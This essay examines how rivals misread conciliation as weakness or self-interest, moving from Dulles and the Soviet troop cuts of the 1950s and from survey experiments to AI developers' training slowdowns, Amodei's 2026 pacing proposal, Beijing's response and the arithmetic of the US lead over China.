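Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, a study of how American officials judged Soviet attempts at reassurance, describes a September 1977 meeting on SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, accepted the lower limits on missiles with multiple warheads that President Carter had wanted. American opponents of the treaty called the resulting compromise a set of American concessions. Carter had given ground on bombers and heavy missiles, but Bowen judges that the Soviets conceded more. By 1978, members of the administration were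 speculating that Moscow was desperate for a treaty because its economy was in trouble.

Reactive devaluation predicts that a rival will value a pause in pretraining more while demanding it than after the developer agrees to it. Once pretraining stops, the rival will start to notice that reinforcement learning continues. It may be right to complain about this, as it would have been about some of the pauses of 2026. To tell whether the rival has changed its standard, someone would have to ask it beforehand how much it would value a pause in pretraining alone.

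### Dulles and the Soviet troop cuts

*The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) is the best-known study of an official who attributed conciliation to weakness. It examines how the beliefs of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, affected his perceptions of the Soviet Union. Holsti distinguished a belief system, which is a person's complete view of the world, from an image, which is one part of that view, such as Dulles's picture of the Soviet Union.

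Holsti collected over 3,500 of Dulles's assertions about the Soviet Union from more than 400 public documents, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. He scored them on four scales: how hostile Soviet policy was, how strong the country was, how well its policies were succeeding, and how good or bad it was in general. He then compared the scores from one period to the next.

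When Dulles saw less hostility from the Soviet Union, he also tended to see the country as weaker and less successful. His general opinion of it hardly changed. He seems to have attributed friendlier behavior to Soviet difficulties, which let him keep his view of the Soviet character.

The inherent bad faith model, which grew out of Holsti's work on Dulles, describes an observer who assumes that an adversary is permanently hostile. The observer treats hostile acts as confirmation and attributes friendly ones to weakness or trickery, so almost nothing the adversary does can count as evidence against the assumption.

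The correlation can't prove that Dulles was wrong. The Soviet Union may have been friendlier when it was weaker, in which case an unbiased observer would have produced the same one. Dulles was also speaking in public, and a secretary of state who wants Congress to keep paying for a strong military has good reason to say American pressure is working.

Private records from the same years help with both problems. In August 1955 the Soviet Union announced a cut of 640,000 to its armed forces, and in May 1956 a further cut of 1.2 million. It asked for nothing in return. American officials thought the size of its army was the Soviet Union's greatest advantage, so a large cut should have been a convincing signal. Bowen used National Security Council minutes and other archival records to find out why it wasn't.

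Dulles privately believed that the Soviets were weak. In November 1955 he told the council that military spending had become too great a burden for the Soviets and that they might cut it even without an agreement. On May 10, 1956, a few days before Moscow announced the larger cut, he said that they needed more workers in industry and agriculture. He also suspected them of trying to undermine West German rearmament. In public, he told reporters that he would rather have the discharged soldiers standing guard than making atomic bombs.

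President Eisenhower thought instead the Soviets were copying his "New Look" policy, which relied more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers, and that they wanted to make the United States look obstructive if it didn't respond. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, dismissed the cuts too. He had told the council in January that the Soviets would break any agreement if they could gain by it. Intelligence estimates held that Soviet forces were becoming more effective as they prepared for nuclear war.

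The three men therefore disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was weakening, modernizing or preparing to cheat, but all thought the cuts were little reason to trust it.

They also had good reasons for doubt. The Soviet Union had never published detailed figures for its forces, so American officials couldn't tell how much of the reduction was new and how much corrected an old overestimate. Analysts long believed that the Soviet military had about 5.8 million members in 1955, but its authorized strength was 4.8 million, according to Soviet documents since made public. Moscow could also call up the discharged men again, and they were already trained. Dulles had told the council in January 1956 that the Soviets could expand their forces quickly and quietly, so he didn't invent the objection to dismiss the May announcement.

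Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did have economic reasons for cutting the army, since he wanted to move money and workers into the civilian economy. He also believed that nuclear weapons had made a huge army less necessary, and he hoped that a smaller one would remove the West's excuse for refusing to negotiate. Bowen concludes that the economy encouraged the cuts but did not force them, because the labor shortage wasn't that severe and Khrushchev could have found workers in less politically risky ways.

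Dulles was therefore right about one of the motives, and he had anticipated cuts in November 1955, but he mistook a choice for a necessity. An observer who finds that a developer is short of chips can easily make the same mistake.

In the autumn of 1956 the Soviet army invaded Hungary. Dulles took Moscow's need for force to keep control there as further evidence that communism was declining. That was a fair point about Hungary, but he had now seen weakness both when Moscow sent soldiers home and when it sent them to fight. If he would also have seen weakness had Moscow let Hungary go, he learned nothing new about Soviet strength from the invasion.

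American officials did not always dismiss Soviet reassurance. Bowen examined nine cases and thinks the officials judged five correctly, including troop cuts in 1960 and 1988. He argues that they believed a Soviet leader who took a political risk at home, for example by going against his own military. The 1956 case doesn't fit this explanation well, and he finds that the officials' existing views of the Soviet Union explain it better. Nine cases that one researcher selected and graded can't establish how common the bias was, but they do show that officials could overcome it.

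If Bowen is right about political risk, an AI company's chief executive may persuade rivals more by openly defying investors than by quietly losing the same amount of money.

### What experiments have found

Archives can't show how Dulles would have reacted to the same troop cut by a country he trusted. Experimenters can vary a single feature of a conciliatory act, such as who makes it or how large it is, and see how reactions change. Most of their participants have been students or members of the public, so officials may react differently.

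In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) report two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, and opinion became more polarized. Such a concession would be most useful if it reassured the people who distrusted Iran most. Kertzer and colleagues explain this result by motivated skepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's broader beliefs and find fault with evidence that doesn't.

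Opinion can also polarize without any bias. Suppose two people agree that a concession is twice as likely to come from a cooperative government as from a hostile one. The first puts the chance that the government is cooperative at 50%, and the second puts it at 5%. After the concession, the first person's estimate rises to 67% and the second's to about 10%. The gap has grown from 45 percentage points to 57, although both people doubled their odds, as Bayes's rule requires. A researcher looking for bias therefore needs to compare changes in odds as well as in percentage points.

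A developer that pauses at great expense could see the same pattern. People who already trusted it would trust it noticeably more, while its harshest critics would barely change their minds.

In April and May 2021, the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested whether Americans respond better to an overture from a foreign dove, who prefers diplomacy, or a foreign hawk, who prefers military solutions. In their scenario, set in 2027, a fictional Russian president closes military bases in the Arctic and says he hopes to find common ground with the United States. Respondents read that he had a reputation as either a hawk or a dove, and that he closed either one base or all but two.

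In one experiment, with 2,186 respondents, the United States began with nine Arctic bases and Russia with seven. The other experiment, with 2,389 respondents, reversed the numbers. Respondents then said whether the American president should close bases in return.

| Result | United States stronger at first | Russia stronger at first |
|---|---|---|
| Support for closing American bases after a small gesture | 37% | 18% |
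| Support after a large gesture | 45% | 44% |
| Extra support for a dove, small gesture | 16 points | Under 3 points |
| Extra support for a dove, large gesture | 12 points | 6 points |
| Extra belief that a dove wants peace, small gesture | 31 points | 31 points |

The difference of under 3 points is small enough to be due to chance. Yet people in that condition were more likely to think that the dove wanted peace, by as much as when the United States was stronger. They believed him but still didn't want to close bases, because Russia would have stayed ahead. A rival that refuses to match a developer's slowdown may likewise have understood the developer's intentions.

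The large gesture is harder to interpret. It left Russia with two bases, so an American who distrusted the Russian president could still have felt safe enough to reciprocate.

Mattes and Weeks expected the large gesture to narrow the gap between the hawk and the dove, since people had more to learn about the hawk, but the gap barely narrowed. When the United States was stronger, the gap in perceived sincerity fell only from 31 points to 28. An unbiased observer might respond the same way, so this isn't necessarily prejudice against hawks. Suppose she gives a hawk a 20% chance of being sincere and a dove a 60% chance, and then sees a gesture that is three times as likely from a sincere leader. Her estimates rise to 43% and 82%, and the gap shrinks only from 40 points to 39. A gesture ten times as likely from a sincere leader would narrow it to about 22. The respondents may have thought that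 closing bases was only modest evidence of sincerity.

Officials might not answer as the public did. Mattes and Weeks found that respondents who resembled political elites in age, gender, education, income and interest in politics differed little from the rest, but real officials have intelligence reports and firmer opinions about particular leaders. The experiments also asked whether the Russian president wanted peace, not whether weakness had forced him to close the bases, so they are only indirect evidence about suspicions of weakness.

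Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold used laboratory games, usually played by students, to test a conciliation strategy Charles Osgood had proposed in 1962. Osgood's idea was that one superpower should announce small concessions, carry them out on schedule and keep the ability to retaliate. In the games, announcing cooperative moves and then making them tended to increase trust, and keeping roughly equal power helped protect the conciliatory player from exploitation. This suggests that a developer with chips to spare will get a better response to a pause than one that is visibly struggling, as the theory of costly signals also predicts.

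The game that Yoder and Haynes ran at Purdue may be the best evidence of suspicion without good cause. Players cooperated less than the odds warranted. They knew those odds, so bad experiences with earlier partners couldn't justify their caution.

### When weakness is the best guess

An observer who usually reads a slowdown as weakness may be right. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to go as fast as they can, while failed training runs and late chip deliveries are common.

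Suppose that 80 out of 100 slowdowns come from inability and 20 from restraint, and that 90% of the developers exercising restraint announce that they slowed for safety, while 30% of the others say the same thing to save face. There will be 42 announcements, 18 of them from developers that chose to slow down. A developer exercising restraint is three times as likely to make the announcement, but the probability that an announced slowdown reflects restraint is still only 43%. An observer who attributes every announced slowdown to weakness will be right more often than not, but will misjudge those 18 developers.

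Observers have some historical reason to doubt that a slowdown is deliberate. Soviet officials said that they had never tried to race to the Moon, and some German physicists implied that they had chosen not to build a bomb. Both claims turned out to be false or badly exaggerated. An AI developer that can't keep up has an obvious reason to say that it slowed down by choice.

Nobody knows what proportion of slowdowns come from weakness. Observers can't count unannounced restraint, and they rarely learn the real reason for a delay. If they classify doubtful cases as weakness because they believe weakness is common, and then cite those cases as proof that it is common, they are using their assumption as evidence for itself. Jervis warned that events often provide less independent support for an observer's beliefs than they seem to.

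A rival can also have good reason to act cautiously when it thinks a slowdown is probably restraint. Suppose that a rival gains 1 by matching a sincere slowdown and loses 4 by matching an insincere one. If p is the probability of sincerity, matching is worthwhile only when:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

This requires p to be above 80%, so a rival that thinks the developer is probably sincere, but puts the probability at only 70%, should keep going. Capability affects the possible loss. Bowen reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told the president in May 1979 that growing Soviet strength was making even benign Soviet intentions suspect.

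This is a strong argument for caution but a poor one for reading a slowdown as weakness. A rival that fears misplaced trust should worry most that the developer is hiding its strength. If the rival decides that the developer is weak, it may become complacent. In 1956, for example, Dulles thought the Soviet Union was under economic strain, while the intelligence view was that its army was becoming more effective. Both views were reasons not to trust the cuts, but they had very different implications for how much the United States needed to spend on defense.

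A rival that reads slowing as weakness may also push harder, because it thinks its own speed has exhausted the developer. A developer that had in fact slowed by choice may then decide that it's too risky to stay slow.

### Telling bias from a justified prior

An observer with a low prior and an observer with a bias can reach the same conclusion about a single slowdown, but they should respond differently to new evidence.

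One way to test whether observers underweight evidence of restraint is to give them equally strong evidence of restraint and of inability. Suppose an auditor's report can contain either a finding that is three times as likely under restraint as under inability, or one that is three times as likely under inability. An analyst who starts out 50% confident in restraint should move to 75% after the first finding and to 25% after the second. If she moves only to 60% after the first but all the way to 25% after the second, she is underweighting the evidence of restraint.

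The percentages can mislead when the analyst doesn't start at 50%. If she starts at 20%, the same findings should raise her estimate to 43% or lower it to 8%, a move of 23 points on good news but only 12 on bad news. If she moves the same number of points in both directions, she is underweighting the good news, even though she may appear fair.

It is hard to ensure that the two pieces of news are equally informative. In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study in which 103 college students rated how much each of 45 imaginary news reports would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant. The bad news had more effect than the good. But an accident may reveal more about a plant's managers than a year without one, so the students weren't necessarily biased. News about AI has a similar problem, because the developer usually supplies the good news about itself. Using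 the same independent auditor for both pieces of news would at least remove the difference in sources.

Jervis also advised decision-makers to set a standard in advance, and another test is whether an observer keeps to it. Suppose a company doubts its rival's pause but says that 30 days of idle chips, confirmed by an auditor, would change its mind. If the auditor confirms the 30 days and the company then asks for 60, it may have thought of a new problem, or it may not have meant the first condition. One such change doesn't prove bias, but a series of them would be hard to explain any other way.

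Beliefs that have little to do with each other are also suspicious when they all support the same policy. In the winter of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a military base from Finland. The Finns who thought giving in would be disastrous also tended to think Moscow would back down, while those who thought the concession was tolerable believed Moscow would fight. How much the base mattered should have had little bearing on whether the Soviets were bluffing. Jervis thought the Finns who favored concessions were probably right on both points, so a convenient set of beliefs isn't always wrong. But if an American official believes that slowing down would ruin the United States, that China slows down only when it has to, and that nobody could verify a pause, the official should check each belief separately.

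Interests can have the same effect as beliefs. Jervis pointed out that the CIA would lose its special position if secret intelligence stopped mattering, so he wasn't surprised that it saw a continuing need for its methods. An agency that enforces chip export controls looks successful when a Chinese slowdown is attributed to a chip shortage. That explanation may well be right, but the agency's government should get a second opinion from people whose budget doesn't depend on the answer.

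Jervis recommended having someone argue for the unpopular explanation, preferably a person who believes it. Before the Cuban missile crisis, several ships with unusually large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, which meant their cargo was bulky but light. He thought only someone trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice this. Someone assigned to prove that a rival's slowdown was deliberate would look for evidence that a shortage wouldn't produce, such as idle chips in a working data center or a finished model that the company decided not to sell. This takes staff time and causes arguments, and it may turn up nothing. But if nobody is assigned to do it, analysts who expect to find a shortage will probably stop looking once they find one.

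## Restraint read as a bid for advantage

An auditor who finds idle chips in a working data center can show a rival that a developer slowed down by choice, but the rival may still think the choice was unfriendly. A football team that is winning late in a match often passes the ball around slowly, and its opponents understand that it is protecting its lead.

A rival that suspects a developer of self-serving restraint already accepts that the developer could have gone faster. The rival still needs to know whether the developer would have slowed down even with no advantage to gain. If so, any advantage is a side effect of the restraint.

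### Three alleged motives

A developer that is ahead may want to keep its lead. Suppose it is 6 points ahead on some measure of ability and gains 1 point a month, while its rival gains 1.2. The rival catches up in 30 months. If both work at half speed, it takes 60 months, and if both stop, the leader stays ahead for as long as the pause lasts. A leader that cared only about winning could therefore support a joint slowdown. It would have no such reason to slow down alone, because the rival would catch up sooner.

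A developer may also want rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. The economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of politics after bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the idea to Anthropic, which it casts as both Baptist and bootlegger. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than new ones. For instance, if outside evaluators cost a company $30 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in April, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $60 million.

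The third alleged motive is to please investors, since calling a model dangerously powerful also advertises it. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. But investors also fund companies to move faster. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI, whose chief executive endorsed Amodei's call, had raised $20 billion to accelerate its work.

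Each of these motives would lead a developer to behave differently. One that wants to keep its lead needs a slowdown that binds its rivals. One that wants to shape regulation cares about who has to comply, and may not need anyone to slow down. One that wants to impress investors before a share sale would talk about slowing down but avoid losing any revenue.

### What Amodei proposed

Critics have accused Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, of serving all three purposes. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

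His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that this would require an exemption from American antitrust law, which restricts such agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

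Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step only. As Infobae observes, this lets outsiders check what Anthropic is doing but doesn't slow the company down. The commitment does little to support the suspicion that he wanted to crush small competitors, since he asked governments to impose the same requirement on other frontier companies, not on every start-up. OpenAI almost immediately promised to match it, which suggests the requirement wouldn't hurt OpenAI much, although Il Foglio could reply that both large companies would benefit from rules that kept others out.

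Amodei also asked Washington to act against China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that it "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted to prevent unauthorized distillation and to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible".

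In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided companies used the time for safety research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China 6 to 7 months behind. On that estimate, the American lead would cover only about half of a one-year delay, and the rest would require Chinese cooperation or a larger lead.

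The New Indian Express complains that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims fit together in his plan because a larger lead would allow a longer slowdown. But that gives Beijing little reason to like the plan, since the restrictions on China would start now and the cooperation might come later.

### Beijing's response

China's foreign ministry responded two days after the essay. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun objected to Amodei's warnings about China, saying that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. He called for all parties to work together.

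An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Stan writes that China's commerce ministry also called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. But KPBS reports that the ministry made similar comments in reply to an American security advisory about distillation, so the ministry may not have been responding to Amodei.

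Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, told Global Times that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down. A Tsinghua University researcher interviewed for the same report noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. People's Daily reprinted the report under a headline that states the motive more directly, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

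Another Global Times report, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), contains the clearest statement of the first alleged motive. Ma Jihua, a telecom expert, said that a company that is ahead and finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would slow down itself. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of slowing down a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Li partly suspects these companies of weakness, since a company with an overwhelming edge wouldn't need an excuse.

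Some of this distrust also exists outside the state media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a personal blog post that DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Liu wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He expected AI to replace him but kept working on it, reasoning that other companies would build it anyway if he held back. American executives give much the same reason for not stopping.

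### Testing the Chinese reading

Beijing had good reason not to take the essay as a sign of goodwill. Someone who only wanted American companies to win would ask Washington to withhold chips from China, and so would someone who sincerely feared both an AI disaster and a Chinese lead. The request doesn't help Beijing tell them apart, and China loses chips in either case. Amodei also offered no sacrifice, writing that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

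But people can sincerely support something that benefits them. A fire insurer that campaigns for sprinklers saves money on claims, but the sprinklers still put out fires. The Chinese critics are right that a joint slowdown would suit American companies, but this doesn't show that Amodei invented the danger.

Il Foglio separates two parts of his case for the danger: the Hugging Face attack and his forecast that a similar group could take over the internet within a year. The attack happened, and METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face each published an account of it. Il Foglio objects that he didn't explain how he reached the forecast. A Chinese official could therefore reject the forecast as self-serving without dismissing the attack.

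American companies' actions are better evidence than the essay. When Ma predicted that no company would slow down, OpenAI had already disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training. It began another pause four days later, and Anthropic announced its six-week training delay in November. Neither company waited for its rivals, which counts against the view that they only wanted others to slow down.

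Ma could reply that OpenAI's pauses were short and partly for repairs, and that METR found Anthropic speeding up. A weaker version of his prediction therefore still holds. No American developer has yet held back long enough to seriously endanger the country's lead over China, since six weeks is a small part of a lead of six months or more.

The comments from Guo, Ma and the others also concern a proposal, which required little sacrifice from its author. They don't show how Beijing would treat a long delay that an auditor had confirmed. An American official who quoted them as proof that China dismisses every pause would be confusing reactions to a proposal with reactions to an actual pause.

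The experts in Qi's report also made a claim that is harder to defend, that the technology executives who wanted to slow down and the American officials who refused were both trying to contain China. Like Dulles's reading of Soviet troop movements, this explanation fits whatever the other side does. The experts have a point about export controls, since, as NDTV observes, Trump and Amodei agree that China must not catch up. The controls are good evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead, but whether American companies speed up or slow down adds little to that evidence.

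Amodei could have given Beijing better evidence by offering something useful to China. The New Indian Express counts three paragraphs in his essay on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The newspaper also describes a two-player model of an AI race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with extreme risks. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists.

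In one of the model's outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it believes a catastrophe would harm it more, but not when its chip supply falls. On this account, sharing evidence of accidents would do more to slow China than withholding chips. But the laggard has to believe the evidence, and Guo had just accused Amodei of fearmongering. Records that Chinese engineers could examine would be more convincing than another essay.

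### The opposite fear in Washington

American critics worried that slowing down would help China. According to KPBS, Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks as arguing that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so every month matters.

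Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* had made a related objection to an August letter in which more than 1,200 AI company employees asked Washington to support an international slowdown. The piece argued that nobody could verify China's compliance, so an agreement would slow only the United States.

Ma thought slowing down would protect the American lead, and Sacks thought the country couldn't risk losing even a month. They can both be right, because the effect depends on what happens to China's pace. Suppose China is six and a half months behind, as 80,000 Hours estimates, and American companies work at half speed for a year. The table measures progress in months of work at each country's normal pace, assuming the two paces are equal.

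| China's pace during the year | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 12 months | 0.5 months |
| Three-quarters | 6 months | 9 months | 3.5 months |
| Half | 6 months | 6 months | 6.5 months |
| One-quarter | 6 months | 3 months | 9.5 months |

The American critics expect something like the first row. The Chinese critics fear the last row, in which Washington tightens its chip controls during the slowdown and ends up further ahead.

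China might also slow down without choosing to. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They can train on American models' answers, copy methods American companies have already proved, and buy similar training tasks more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

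Compute limits set a company back less than they may appear to, because each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. Suppose a company's compute doubles every six months. If it gives up half its compute and the rest keeps doubling at that rate, it stays six months behind its old schedule. That delay would still use up nearly all of a lead of six and a half months if China kept going.

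ChinaTalk expects a delay in releasing models to set the United States back even less. If an American company holds back a model for six months, Chinese companies have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the American lead may stay the same or even grow.

That argument should reassure US officials, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to be suspicious, since American companies could keep using the models they held back. A training delay would be better evidence of restraint but is harder to see.

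Arms control has had a similar problem. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where outsiders could not reliably detect them. An AI agreement that covered only what outsiders could see might restrict releases but not training, and China would have little reason to regard that as a concession.

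American officials could also misread a Chinese slowdown that followed an American one. If Chinese developers slowed down because they had fewer new American models to learn from, the officials might think Beijing was reciprocating, and then be surprised when China sped up again after the next American release.

### How large a lead is enough

Amodei's phrase "as large as possible" doesn't specify when the United States should stop widening its lead and start slowing down. Anthropic was more specific in a May 2026 policy paper, which suggested that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company said such a lead would also help efforts to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts. Based on estimates from ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours, reaching even 12 months would mean nearly doubling the present lead.

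Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. American policies imply that a larger lead is always better, and one way to widen it is to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. This is the process Amodei most wants to control. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

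The worry can persist even as the lead grows. In one version that Qian describes, the United States is good at the most advanced models and China is good at everything else, so the United States must not lose its only advantage. A larger lead won't reassure someone who believes this, because there is then more to lose.

Wanting a margin is reasonable, because estimates of the US lead are uncertain and China may have better models than it has released. But officials can allow for this with a fixed target, rather than one that rises whenever the lead does, which the United States could never meet. If they plan to give up three months of the lead and think their estimate could be wrong by three more, they need a six-month lead.

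A shorter slowdown also leaves officials with fewer Chinese advantages to worry about. Qian asks whether each supposed advantage would matter during the slowdown, and finds that abundant electricity and returning researchers would matter little. A short slowdown therefore requires a lead over what China could do in that time, not over everything it might do in the next twenty years.

Beijing has a harder problem because, for now, the United States would behave the same way whether it planned to slow down after widening its lead or never intended to slow down. Washington could help by stating how large a lead it wants before it slows down. Once the United States reached that lead, Beijing could see whether it slowed down. If Washington kept raising the figure, it would confirm the Chinese suspicion.

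### An incident hotline

The two governments can also explain a slowdown to each other. They held their first official dialogue on AI in 2024. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation.

An incident hotline suits slowdowns that follow an incident better than those that don't. OpenAI's September pause followed one, so an American official could have reported the incident and explained the pause in the same call. Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident, according to Amodei, so an official would have had none to report. To cover a delay like that, the governments would also have to agree to notify each other of major planned pauses.

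A government would also need a reason to believe the explanation. An official covering for a secret program could make the same call, and an honest official might just repeat what a company had said. The call would be more useful if it included details the other side could check later, such as which kinds of training had stopped, which were continuing and when the company expected to resume. A second call could report the restart, which OpenAI took three weeks to announce in October.
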